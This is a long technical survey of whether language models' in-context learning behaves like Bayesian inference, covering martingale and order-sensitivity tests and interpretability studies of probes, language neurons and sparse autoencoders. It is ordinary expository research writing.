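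$$\frac{a}{a+b}\cdot\frac{a+d}{a+b+d}+\frac{b}{a+b}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b+d}=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The result doesn't depend on *d*, so the forecasts still never drift if the urn starts with one ball of each kind and gains two balls instead of one after the second draw. But THH then has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/5 = 1/10, while HHT has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 1/15. A predictor can therefore pass a test of the martingale property without matching any Bayesian model of independent draws. The difference is limited, because Berti and colleagues prove that the proportion of heads still converges and that items far along the sequence become approximately exchangeable. They also prove that a sequence is exchangeable if and only if every reordering of it has the martingale property.

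A Bayesian predictor can also fail the test if some of its sources are not exchangeable. Suppose a list of tosses comes with probability 0.9 from a real coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior on the bias, and with probability 0.1 from a person who invents it by alternating heads and tails. If the inventor is equally likely to start with either side, the posterior probability that the list is invented is 0.625 after HTHT. The forecast for heads is then 0.81 for the next toss but only 0.19 for the one after. These forecasts badly violate the martingale property, even though the Bayesian inference is exact.

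The posterior over sources, however, is always a martingale under the predictor's own forecasts. Another head would raise the inventor's probability to 0.77 and a tail would reduce it to zero, so the average, weighted by the forecast probability of each outcome, is still 0.625. The same holds for any latent variable behind ordinary text, so a perfectly calibrated model's own writing would not, on average, change its estimate of the author. Researchers usually test the forecasts because a language model outputs forecasts, not a posterior.

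### Two kinds of uncertainty

A forecaster can be unsure of the next coin toss because the coin's bias is unknown, or because the coin lands unpredictably even when its bias is known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the latent variable, here the coin's bias, and more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain if we knew the latent variable.

If we score heads as 1 and tails as 0, the variance of the next toss separates into these two parts:

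$$\operatorname{Var}(X)=\underbrace{E[\theta(1-\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

where θ is the coin's bias. With a uniform prior and three heads and one tail, the total is 0.222, of which 0.190 is aleatoric and 0.032 epistemic. After thirty heads and ten tails, the aleatoric part is almost unchanged at 0.189, but the epistemic part has shrunk to 0.0045.

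A single forecast of 2/3 for heads could come from someone who knows that the coin's bias is 2/3 or from someone who has seen only four tosses. Their forecasts differ only when they cover several tosses at once. Someone who knows the bias gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.444, while someone who has seen four tosses gives it 0.476, because for them a first head makes a second more likely. The difference of 0.032 is the epistemic part of the variance, so correlations within a model's sampled continuations can reveal the model's uncertainty about the latent.

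Falck and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A company might use a language model to simulate the other 50 results and decide whether recruiting those patients is worth the cost. If the model's forecasts drift, it will make different predictions for patient 51 and patient 100, although nothing distinguishes them. The spread of the simulated results will also not measure what the company would learn from real patients.

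### Tests from Llama 2 to GPT-4

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three kinds of artificial data. The first was coin tosses that came up 1 with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The second was numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean. The third was patient records written in words, in which a fever raised the probability of a disease from 0.3 to 0.7. For the coin tosses and the numbers, the prompt stated that the observations were independent draws from one distribution.

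For the coins and the normal distribution, Falck and colleagues gave each model 20, 50 or 100 observations and had it continue the list, 200 times in each setting. The main statistic was the average of the first half of the continuation minus the average of the second half, which should be zero apart from sampling noise. Another statistic measured the correlations between nearby items. To allow for noise, they drew the same number of continuations from an exact Bayesian predictor and calculated the usual range of its statistics.

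On coin tosses, most models stayed within this range when the continuation was half as long as the data. GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations became more common when the continuation was twice as long as the data. When Llama 2 and Mistral continued 100 real tosses with 1,000 of their own, their forecasts drifted steadily towards 1.

The normal distribution was harder, partly because each number takes several tokens. With a true mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 failed, even on short continuations. GPT-3.5's samples, however, had a variance of 0.71. A Bayesian predictor that knows the noise has a variance of 1 cannot produce samples with a variance below 1, since uncertainty about the mean can only add to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated from the Bayesian reference on the patient records.

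A further test measured how quickly the epistemic uncertainty shrank as the models saw more tosses. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and closer to the Bayesian rate in Mistral and the larger GPT-3. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few tosses. An unusual prior could explain either of GPT-3.5's errors but not both. Overconfidence after few tosses would require a strong prior close to the true bias, and that prior would also keep the uncertainty small after more tosses.

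Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They are right about exact Bayesian prediction of exchangeable data, because a single clear violation rules it out. The evidence against approximate Bayesian prediction is weaker, because small errors compound over a long continuation. If a model has a 0.5% chance of going off track at each toss, the chance that it has done so is 12% after 25 tosses and 39% after 100. Falck and colleagues expected this, so they concentrated on short continuations and discarded outlying ones.

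The models may also have given some probability to the tosses in the prompt being invented. Web text contains many lists of "random" tosses that people made up, and a predictor that gives some weight to such sources should violate the martingale property, as in the example with the inventor. The violations would then reflect a prior that includes non-exchangeable sources rather than a failure to apply Bayes' rule. This could explain some violations on coin tosses, but it is a less natural explanation for a variance that is too small.

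The violations also do not rule out that the models infer a latent variable internally, because a network could compute a good posterior in its middle layers and lose accuracy when it turns that posterior into tokens.

### What a violation costs

If GPT-3.5's forecasts were otherwise perfect, a variance of 0.71 instead of 1 would add about 0.05 bits per number to its loss. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that the models are not exact Bayesian predictors, but propose judging all such violations by how many extra bits a model needs compared with a Bayesian predictor. They use this measure because a model's training loss depends on the probability it gives to the next item.

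Their main theorem separates out the cost of order. Let *b* be the Bayesian forecast, which ignores the order of the examples, and *q_g* the model's forecast when it reads them in order *g*. If *q̄* is the average of the model's forecasts over all the orders considered, then

$$E_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0.$$

*J* is the extra loss from reading the examples in one arbitrary order instead of averaging over orders. Suppose the right forecast is 2/3, and a model gives 0.60 for one order of the tosses and 0.73 for the other. Its average is correct, so all of the extra loss comes from order, and it is only about 0.015 bits. Quite large swings can therefore add little loss, but they may still matter to someone who has to act on the forecast and could decide differently at 60% than at 73%.

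Chlon and colleagues tested two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models. After 256 tosses, the extra loss per prediction was 0.020 bits for the model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits for the one with 14 billion. With four possible outcomes instead of two, the extra loss was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. Chlon and colleagues mixed the forecasts with 1% of a uniform distribution to prevent an occasional extreme forecast from causing a huge loss, so these figures slightly understate the extra loss of a model that makes such forecasts.

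After 256 tosses, any sensible way of estimating the probability of heads from the counts gives nearly the same answer, so a model's close match to the Bayesian forecast is weak evidence that it uses Bayes' rule in particular. The methods differ more after a few tosses. After four heads in a row, the observed frequency gives heads a probability of 1. Adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail gives 5/6, and the paper's Bayesian reference, which adds half a head and half a tail, gives 0.9. Chlon and colleagues compared the smaller model's forecasts, averaged over different orders of the tosses, with all three rules.

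| Tosses seen | Distance from Bayesian reference (bits) | How much farther from observed frequency | How much farther from add-one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.134 | 0.017 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The model is clearly not just repeating the observed frequency, but that rule is easy to beat. It gives zero probability to any outcome that has not yet occurred, and about half of the four-toss sequences contained only one side of the coin. The add-one rule is harder to beat, but it is Bayesian, since it is the posterior predictive for a uniform prior. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the model's forecasts are approximately Bayesian, but doesn't test that claim against a strong non-Bayesian alternative.

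The models were approximately Bayesian on coin tosses, but they matched a Bayesian predictor much less closely on a regression task with little data, where they had to continue a list of paired numbers. A Bayesian predictor widens its forecast when it has seen few pairs, while ordinary least squares, a standard way of fitting a line, gives a single best estimate with fixed noise. After four pairs, the smaller Qwen model was 0.65 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the least-squares one, but still 0.77 bits away from the Bayesian forecast. With 100 pairs, that distance fell to 0.13 bits.

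Chlon and colleagues could also read the counts of outcomes almost perfectly from the activations of Qwen2.5 7B. When they copied the relevant activations from one coin sequence into another, the forecast for the second sequence moved most of the way to the forecast for the first, while random replacements had almost no effect. So the model uses something like the counts, which are a predictive sufficient statistic for a coin. A rule that isn't Bayesian could use the same counts, so this is not evidence of a posterior.

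### Sensitivity to order

Earlier work had found much larger order effects. According to Falck and colleagues, Lu and colleagues reported in 2021 that reordering the examples in a prompt could change a model's text classification accuracy from nearly state-of-the-art to no better than guessing.

Chlon and colleagues measured smaller effects in a newer model, Qwen2.5 7B. They gave it 1,200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and put eight worked examples before each question in 16 different orders. The probability that the model assigned to the right answer typically varied by 1.6 percentage points between orders. Averaging the forecasts over orders raised accuracy only from 69.9%, for a typical single order, to 70.1%. Of the 359 questions that the averaged forecast got wrong, the model got 319 wrong in every order.

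Order sensitivity increased the loss more when the prompt contained passages of evidence in arbitrary order. On these questions, averaging over orders reduced the loss of Qwen2.5 7B by 0.10 nats per token, ten times the reduction for Llama 3.1 8B. Order sensitivity therefore depends on both the task and the model, so a small effect on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a small effect on another.

Apart from the causal mask, a transformer gets information about token order only from the positions it is given. Chlon and colleagues restarted these positions at each example in Qwen2.5 7B, without retraining the model. On coin-like data, the variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21, and the loss rose only slightly. But on a control task in which the first example determined the answer, this raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. A model trained on ordinary text needs to use order, and it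 has to infer from the prompt when order is irrelevant.

### Transformers trained on the task itself

Small transformers can come much closer to exact Bayesian prediction if they are trained on suitable data. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained one on groups of regression problems. Each prompt contained 20 solved problems whose hidden coefficients came from a common prior, followed by a new problem from the same prior. The transformer had to infer the prior from the solved problems and apply it to the new one. When the prior was of a kind used in training, the transformer's forecasts were almost identical to those of an exact Bayesian calculation given the same information.

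When the prior lay outside the training range and the network had few examples of the new problem, the network did better than the exact calculation, which uses the range of priors in the training data. The network was therefore no longer following that calculation. Zhu and colleagues suspect that it extrapolates to priors it has not seen.

*Universal priors* describes another way a trained network can depart from Bayes' rule. The output of a transformer with no causal mask and no information about positions depends only on the proportions of its inputs, so its forecast is the same after three heads in four tosses as after thirty in forty. If it was trained on sequences of four tosses, that forecast will be a 0.67 probability of heads, although the right probability after forty tosses is 0.74. This is equivalent to counting each of the forty tosses as a tenth of a toss, which statisticians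 call using a fractional posterior.

This also breaks the martingale property. After three heads and one tail, one imagined toss moves the network's average forecast from 0.667 to 0.656, because the network treats five tosses as if they were four. Language models receive information about positions, so they needn't make this error. But any model that gives too little weight to evidence in long sequences will drift in a similar way.

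Falck and colleagues tried to correct the smaller GPT-3 by training it further on 10,000 sequences of flips from coins with random biases. Its forecasts then satisfied the martingale property better, but it still failed some tests.

### Forecasts and learning curves

Other tests, such as the coin experiments by Gupta and colleagues, use observations that researchers supply, so the model never has to read its own samples. Gupta and colleagues found that example tosses influenced predictions more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias. Their evidence for approximately Bayesian updates conflicts less with Falck and colleagues' results than it seems to, because small errors in each forecast can accumulate when a model continues its own sequence.

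*BayesBench* (2026) found larger errors in a conversational format. Models saw 100 coin tosses one at a time and, after each, had to predict whether the next would be heads or tails. Their probabilities moved in the right direction, more clearly in larger models. But smaller models often stayed too close to 1/2, while larger ones often moved close to 0 or 1 when the Bayesian forecast was far from both. The wording of the task may explain part of these errors. If a coin lands heads three times in four, the best single prediction is always heads, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on "heads" may be giving its best guess rather than the probability of heads.

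Learning curves are an even less direct test. Arora and colleagues fitted their Bayesian formula to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and to the synthetic corpus. Its average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 to 0.168 for three formulas not based on Bayes' rule, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The formula also assumes that every example in the prompt provides the same evidence, so a poor fit would not have ruled out Bayesian inference either. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' behavior is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but don't claim to have proved it.

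### Bayesian behaviour without Bayesian beliefs

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, tested behaviour and internal inference separately. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user and then sees which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the assistant has five rounds to learn how much each feature matters to the user. The user's preferences are the latent variable, and they have few enough possible values to calculate the posterior exactly.

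The study compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. One had no training on the task, another had learned to imitate the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, and a third had trained on the flights users actually preferred. In the last round, the version trained on Bayesian recommendations agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, and the version trained on true preferences agreed 69% of the time. The untrained version did little better than the 33% expected from guessing.

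In theory, training on true preferences should also lead to Bayesian forecasts, because the posterior predictive has the lowest expected loss. But true preferences are a noisy signal. Early in a conversation, the best recommendation given the evidence so far is often wrong for that user, so learning from outcomes probably takes more data than copying a Bayesian assistant. The comparison also slightly favours the model that copies the assistant, because the assistant recommends the flight with the highest expected value to the user, which is not always the one the user is most likely to choose.

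Probes could recover information about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained versions, more accurately in the one trained on Bayesian recommendations. To test whether the models used this information, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced part of the activations with a pattern representing a different preference, then checked whether the recommendation changed or stayed the same as it should. The version trained on Bayesian recommendations scored 77%. The version trained on true preferences scored 52%, close to chance, although probes could recover the information from it too.

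Feeding the beliefs decoded by the probes into the exact formula for choosing a flight raised agreement with the Bayesian assistant by only 2 points, to 86%, for the model trained on Bayesian recommendations, but by 9 points, to 78%, for the other model. The first model was already using its beliefs well, and most of its remaining errors seem to come from the beliefs themselves. The second model did not fully use the information it had about the user.

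This is direct evidence that Bayesian behaviour or a successful probe is not enough to show that a model reasons as a Bayesian internally. One of the models did use its beliefs to some extent, so the result is not evidence against internal inference in general. Both models had special training, so the study can't show what ordinary pretraining produces. The version without it did poorly, which suggests that pretraining alone did not prepare this model to infer preferences from a few choices in this format.

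### Instruction tuning and the age of the models

The theorems about Bayesian prediction apply to pretraining, but many of these tests used models with further training. In Falck and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only instruction-tuned models and generally did worst. The larger GPT-3 is otherwise similar to GPT-3.5 and came closer to the Bayesian reference, which suggests that instruction tuning made the forecasts less Bayesian. This remains a plausible guess, because there is only one such pair and OpenAI has not fully described how the models were trained.

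In a controlled experiment, Arora and colleagues took small models trained on the synthetic corpus and trained them further on text from one of the five sources. The Bayesian formula then fitted the models' learning curves less well, with its error rising from 0.028 to 0.070. Training that rewarded preferred continuations over others, a common alignment method, raised the error to 0.085. But the other formulas also fitted less well, so these results don't show that the models had moved away from Bayes' rule in particular. Training on one source mainly changed the estimated prior over sources, and did so more slowly in larger models.

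The models are also old. Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4 date from 2023, and Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 from 2024. Newer and larger models might make better forecasts, but the larger models in *BayesBench* were often more overconfident. The strongest current models are hard to test if their developers don't release the versions from before instruction tuning or the full next-token probabilities. Falck and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 out of some experiments because they had limited access to it.

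Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that calculates (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) in its reasoning and reports the result is applying Bayes' rule explicitly, so a correct answer is not evidence of implicit inference. Testing for implicit inference requires forecasts that the model makes without writing out a calculation.

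## What networks encode about the document they are reading

A network's predictions don't show how it computes them, so researchers also study its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. If a network infers a latent property of the whole document, such as its language or topic, some activations should depend on that property, stay fairly steady from one token to the next, and affect the predictions.

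### Probes, and information that goes unused

At every token, each layer of a transformer produces a list of activations. To build a probe for French, researchers record these lists for texts labelled "French" or "not French" and fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. They then measure its accuracy on new texts. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a fitted weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold.

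In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited their probes to a few neurons, and often to one. A neuron here is a single position in a layer's list of activations. A probe this small can't compute much itself, so its success is better evidence of what the network encodes than a larger probe's would be.

A probe can still mislead, because its result depends on the comparison texts. A probe trained to separate politicians' names from random words may select a neuron that responds to people in general, while one trained to separate politicians from other people may select a neuron that responds to anything political. Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly on their test set. In a wider sample of text, titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activity, and most of the rest came from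 section headings.

Even a reliable probe shows only that information can be decoded. A reader can tell a text's language from the text itself, so a probe would also find the language in a network that only copied its input. To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to alter that information and see what happens to the predictions. In an ablation, they hold a neuron at zero or at an average value, which removes whatever it contributed about the particular text. They can also set a neuron to the value it would have in a different kind of document.

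### Decoding topics

*Deep de Finetti* used probes to test whether language models encode a document's topics. The researchers generated documents from latent Dirichlet allocation, so they knew each document's true topic proportions, and trained small language models on the text. They then used a probe to identify each document's largest topic from the models' activations, and compared the probe's accuracy with the topic model's on documents with increasingly mixed topics.

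| Documents | Probe on the network | Topic model |
|---|---|---|
| Least mixed | 83% | 87% |
| More mixed | 76% | 83% |
| Most mixed | 71% | 80% |

The topic model is a fairer benchmark than 100% accuracy, because a short document with two topics of similar size may not reveal which is larger. Measured against the topic model, the activations contain most of the available information, although the gap widens from 4 points to 9 as the topics become more mixed.

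A control makes the result less impressive. Word embeddings trained directly to identify the topic, with no language model involved, also did well. This is to be expected when word order carries no information. If a document has a single topic *k*, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(k\mid w_1,\dots,w_n)=\log p(k)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid k)+\text{constant},$$

so each word contributes a fixed amount to each topic's score, wherever it appears. In the earlier example, "storm" was 40 times as likely under the weather topic as under the weaponry topic, so each occurrence adds ln 40, or about 3.7, to the score for weather relative to weaponry. A linear probe can do this addition itself if the activations preserve a rough tally of the words. For documents with several topics, the sum is only an approximation, but it is often good enough to find the largest one. High accuracy therefore doesn't establish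 that the network combined the evidence.

The second part of the study used real corpora, where the true topics are unknown, so the researchers fitted a topic model to each corpus and used its estimates as the target. Probes recovered these estimates better from GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT than from a GPT-2 with untrained weights. Even an untrained network passes on some information about its input, so this comparison isolates what training adds. BERT is trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so its result suggests that next-word prediction is not the only training task that leads a network to encode topics.

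### One unit for sentiment

A much older network provides a clear example of a single activation that affects the output. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes a recurrent network with 4,096 units, trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was trained only to predict the next byte, and its training data had no sentiment labels.

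The researchers then fitted a classifier to the units' values, with a penalty that favours using few of them, and noticed that its predictions depended almost entirely on one unit. A threshold on this unit alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

They also fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network generated text. The reviews mostly came out favourable or unfavourable to match, so the network uses the unit. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, a web page about the work, compares this to a dial. The control is imperfect. One sample with the unit fixed to negative begins by calling the product a "great little item" before complaining that it is hard to attach.

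It is less clear that the unit represents a document-level latent. Its value rises and falls as a review moves between praise and criticism, so it seems to track something closer to a changing state than the reviewer's fixed overall verdict. Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of local sentiment. On longer reviews of businesses, a classifier using all the units was slightly less accurate than one that counted short strings of words (95.2% against 95.6%). Radford and colleagues suspected that the network focused on the last few sentences at the expense of the whole document.

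### Neurons that detect a language

A document's language is a better candidate for a fixed latent, and it strongly affects which words come next. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to it in Pythia, a family of research transformers, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found neurons that were active on almost every token of French text and almost nowhere else, and similar ones for US patents and the programming language Go. The Go neuron responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, so it depends on the surrounding document as well as the current token.

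In the smallest model, setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, removing a single neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. A larger network probably spreads the information over more neurons, so a small effect from removing one doesn't mean the information is unimportant.

These neurons don't follow document boundaries exactly. Many of the code neurons switch off inside comments, and the French neuron responds to French names in English text. This may help prediction, because comments are ordinary prose and a network that treated the whole file as code would predict the comments badly.

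In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) examined how the smallest Pythia model uses a neuron that detects German. They ablated the neuron by holding it at its average value on English text, which raised the model's loss on German text from European Parliament speeches by over 10%.

The neuron directly raises the probabilities of common German tokens. It also activates neurons in later layers that detect the start of a common German sequence and predict its next token. This roughly matches the mixture equation, in which evidence that the source is German should favour words that are frequent in German and change which continuations are likely after the last few words. Ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on a set of three-token German sequences chosen because the neuron mattered to them.

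The neuron could be computing a posterior probability or acting as a simple switch. German and English differ in so many words that the posterior is close to 0 or 1 after a short phrase, so the two kinds of neuron would look the same. Distinguishing between them would require text that stays ambiguous for longer, such as a list of names.

Quirke and colleagues also followed the neuron through copies of the model saved during training. By the 13th copy, the neuron already distinguished German from English with a score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. At the 20th, ablating it raised the loss on German by only 0.4%. The effect grew gradually and passed 10% by the 100th. So for a long period, a probe would have shown that the model detected German, although the model's predictions hardly depended on this neuron.

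At some point in training, 229 neurons distinguished the two languages well, but ablating most of them one at a time had no noticeable effect on the loss. Some may have been redundant, since removing one of several copies changes little. Most also stopped distinguishing the languages soon after they started.

It is not obvious why the model came to rely on the neuron. It could already predict the German sequences before those predictions depended on language detection, and this dependence did not improve them much. Quirke and colleagues speculate that it stops the later neurons from wrongly activating on other text.

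### Sparse autoencoders

Few neurons are as easy to interpret as these. Gurnee and colleagues found one that responded to "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. In this arrangement, called superposition, no single neuron corresponds to a feature.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this without labels. It is a separate small network that converts a list of activations **x** into a much longer list of feature values **f**, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from those:

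$$\mathbf f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf x+\mathbf b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf f+\mathbf b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here σ sets small or negative values to zero. Training makes **x̂** close to **x** while keeping the number of active features low. In one typical setup for Google's Gemma 2 2B, the autoencoder maps 2,304 activations to about 16,000 features, of which around 20 are active per token. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

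Many features that sparse autoencoders find describe a single token's role, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence. Language models might represent little beyond such shallow patterns, or they might represent more that the autoencoders miss. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) favour the second explanation in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, give a mathematical reason to agree. An autoencoder that minimises squared error plus a penalty λ*R*(**f**) is looking for the most probable feature values under a prior proportional to exp(−λ*R*(**f**)). The total penalty for a text is the sum of the penalties at its tokens, so the prior is a product:

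$$P(\mathbf f_1,\dots,\mathbf f_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(\mathbf f_t).$$

Under this prior, the features active at one token provide no information about the features active at the next. A document-level latent would violate this assumption. Suppose a feature for "legal text" stays active throughout a 500-token contract. It takes up one of the 20 or so features the autoencoder can activate at each token, even though it adds almost no new information after the first sentence. If the autoencoder can activate too few features, it may drop this one or split it into several narrower ones.

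Real activations don't fit the prior. In two pretrained models, Lubana and colleagues could reconstruct up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations from those of the previous 500 tokens. Chance would explain only part of this, since 500 random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions would capture about 22% of a random vector's variance. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations also grew steadily with position in the text, whereas a standard autoencoder assumes that it stays the same.

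### Separating slow features from fast ones

Both 2025 papers respond by building assumptions about time into the method. Bhalla and colleagues reserve 20% of an autoencoder's features for "high-level" information. These features must reconstruct the activations as well as they can alone, and the other 80% fill in what is left. An extra loss term makes the high-level features at neighbouring tokens resemble each other. Take one token from each of *N* text samples. If **u***ᵢ* stands for the high-level features at the token from sample *i*, **v***ᵢ* for those at the token just before it, and *s* for a measure of similarity, the main part of this term is the average over the samples of

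$$-\log\frac{e^{s(\mathbf u_i,\mathbf v_i)}}{e^{s(\mathbf u_i,\mathbf v_1)}+\dots+e^{s(\mathbf u_i,\mathbf v_N)}}.$$

The fraction is the probability of picking a token's true neighbour from *N* candidates by similarity alone. Constant features would make every candidate equally similar, so the method can't succeed by learning them.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the features on exam questions, using probes to identify the subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Their method did much better than standard autoencoders on subject and question, with little or no loss on part of speech. It also reconstructed Gemma's activations about as well, explaining 75% of the variance, compared with 75% and 76% for the standard autoencoders. In a variant tested on a smaller Pythia model, they compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour.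 Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points on question and fell by 10 on part of speech, so the choice of comparison partly determines which kind of feature the method learns.

The training rewards stability, so stable features are unsurprising. Their match with the exam subjects is better evidence, because the training did not use those labels.

They also joined four texts end to end: a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The most active features changed sharply at the joins and stayed fairly steady within each text, though some features remained active in the next, unrelated text. This fits Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that models trained on packed documents still direct much of their attention to the previous document.

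To test whether the model uses these features, Bhalla and colleagues turned up 30 of them, one at a time, while the model wrote. Another language model judged whether the text reflected the feature and whether it was coherent. High-level features did better on the two measures combined than features from existing autoencoders. Turning up an ordinary feature too far often made the model repeat one word, whereas turning up a high-level feature changed what the text was about. A feature that is normally active throughout a document is also easier to keep turned up, because the resulting activations look more like those of a real document.

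Lubana and colleagues instead predict as much of the current activations as possible from earlier ones, then apply the sparsity assumption only to the remainder. The predictable part separated stories into events and distinguished a user's turns from an assistant's in a conversation, which standard autoencoders did poorly. It also helped with garden-path sentences, which readers at first parse incorrectly. An event in a story lasts for many tokens and then ends, so a method designed to find slowly changing features will find evolving states as well as latents that stay fixed throughout the document.

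*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) has since applied Bhalla and colleagues' method to text in which a model writes out its reasoning, because reasoning develops over many tokens rather than at isolated positions.

### Rebuilding predictions from topics

In *Explicit Bayesian Inference to Uncover the Latent Themes of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce a model's predictions with an explicit topic model instead of decomposing its activations. At each position in a text, their method uses the final activations of Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B model to estimate a distribution over 50 or 100 topics. Each topic is a set of scores for 2,000 common words. The method combines the topics in the estimated proportions and is trained to match Llama's probabilities for the next word. Its predictions depend on the earlier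 text only through these proportions, so the proportions have to serve as an approximate predictive sufficient statistic.

The resulting topics were more coherent than those of five standard topic models. On news articles with 50 topics, GPT-4o rated the relatedness of the words within topics at 2.74 out of 3, compared with 2.44 for the best alternative. The topics also helped in choosing examples for a prompt. When Li and colleagues picked examples whose topics were similar to those of the article being classified, an instruction-tuned Llama classified encyclopedia articles with 74% accuracy. Its accuracy was 66% with examples picked by comparing next-word probabilities directly, and 53% with no examples.

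Unlike ordinary topic models, these topics group words that could replace one another in a sentence. One film topic contains "crime", "drama", "thriller", "romance" and "comedy", and one for written works contains "book", "novel", "trilogy" and "memoir". An ordinary topic model would group "film" with "director" and "role", which occur in the same documents but in different positions in a sentence. The difference arises because the next word depends on grammar and the last few words as well as on the theme, so a variable that has to predict it alone will mix fast-changing and slow-changing information. The topics' coherence doesn't show that Llama's own computation uses these topics, because a topic model can summarise another system's outputs however that system produced them.

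The successor, *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models*, avoids the problem of mixed timescales by prompting the language model for a one-word label for the whole document. It trains a topic model to match the probabilities that the language model gives to each candidate word, without generating the label itself. The training target for a forum post about a hockey player's trade can then give weight to "hockey" and "sports" even if neither word appears in the post.

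This worked well for short texts, which give ordinary topic models few words to count. On programming questions, training the same topic model on these probabilities instead of word counts raised the share of questions whose assigned topic matched their true category from 0.27 to as much as 0.80. When the researchers used the topics to find similar questions, 87% of the best version's top five results came from the right category, compared with 31% for the best existing method.

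A language model can therefore name a document's theme when prompted. These experiments don't test whether it relies on the theme when it simply continues the document.

### Forcing inference through a bottleneck

One might expect a network that infers the right latent to generalise better than one that relies on shortcuts. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) tested this by changing the architecture. They trained small transformers from scratch on tasks where a latent **z**, such as the coefficients in linear regression, connects inputs to outputs. Each prompt contained solved examples *D* and a new input *x*.

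In an ordinary transformer, the new input can attend directly to the examples, so the network can answer by comparing *x* with similar cases, as in Han and colleagues' weighted vote. The modified network has two stages. One reads only the examples and compresses them into a short list of numbers, and the other sees only that list and the new input:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=p_{\text{predict}}\big(y\mid x,\;z_{\text{summary}}(D)\big).$$

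The bottleneck prevents direct comparison, so the summary has to contain whatever the examples reveal about the task. The two kinds of network had the same number of parameters.

On new prompts like those in training, both networks did well, with the ordinary transformer usually slightly ahead. Mittal and colleagues then ran harder tests. For regression and classification, they drew the new inputs from a distribution three times as wide as in training. For visual puzzles, a potion game, and gene activity data, they used combinations of hidden factors that had never occurred together in training. The bottleneck gave no significant advantage. Both networks failed on regression, where the ordinary transformer lost slightly less accuracy, and both did fairly well on the other tasks.

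On most tasks, a linear probe could read the true latent from the summary accurately, and much better than from the raw examples, so a missing latent doesn't explain the result there. The comparison with the raw examples also rules out the objection to the topic probes, because it shows that the first stage had computed the latent and not merely passed on the data. Adding a training objective that explicitly rewarded the correct latent brought almost no further improvement.

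The researchers next replaced the learned prediction stage with the true formula, which for linear regression multiplies the inferred coefficients by the new input and adds up the results. This greatly improved performance on unfamiliar inputs and effectively solved most tasks, so the weak point was the step from latent to answer. If the examples imply a slope of 2, the answer for an input of 6 should be 12. But if nearly all the training inputs lay between −3 and 3, a prediction stage that learned to approximate multiplication only within that range might output 8, even though the summary contains the right slope. Training did little to correct this, because such inputs rarely affected the loss.

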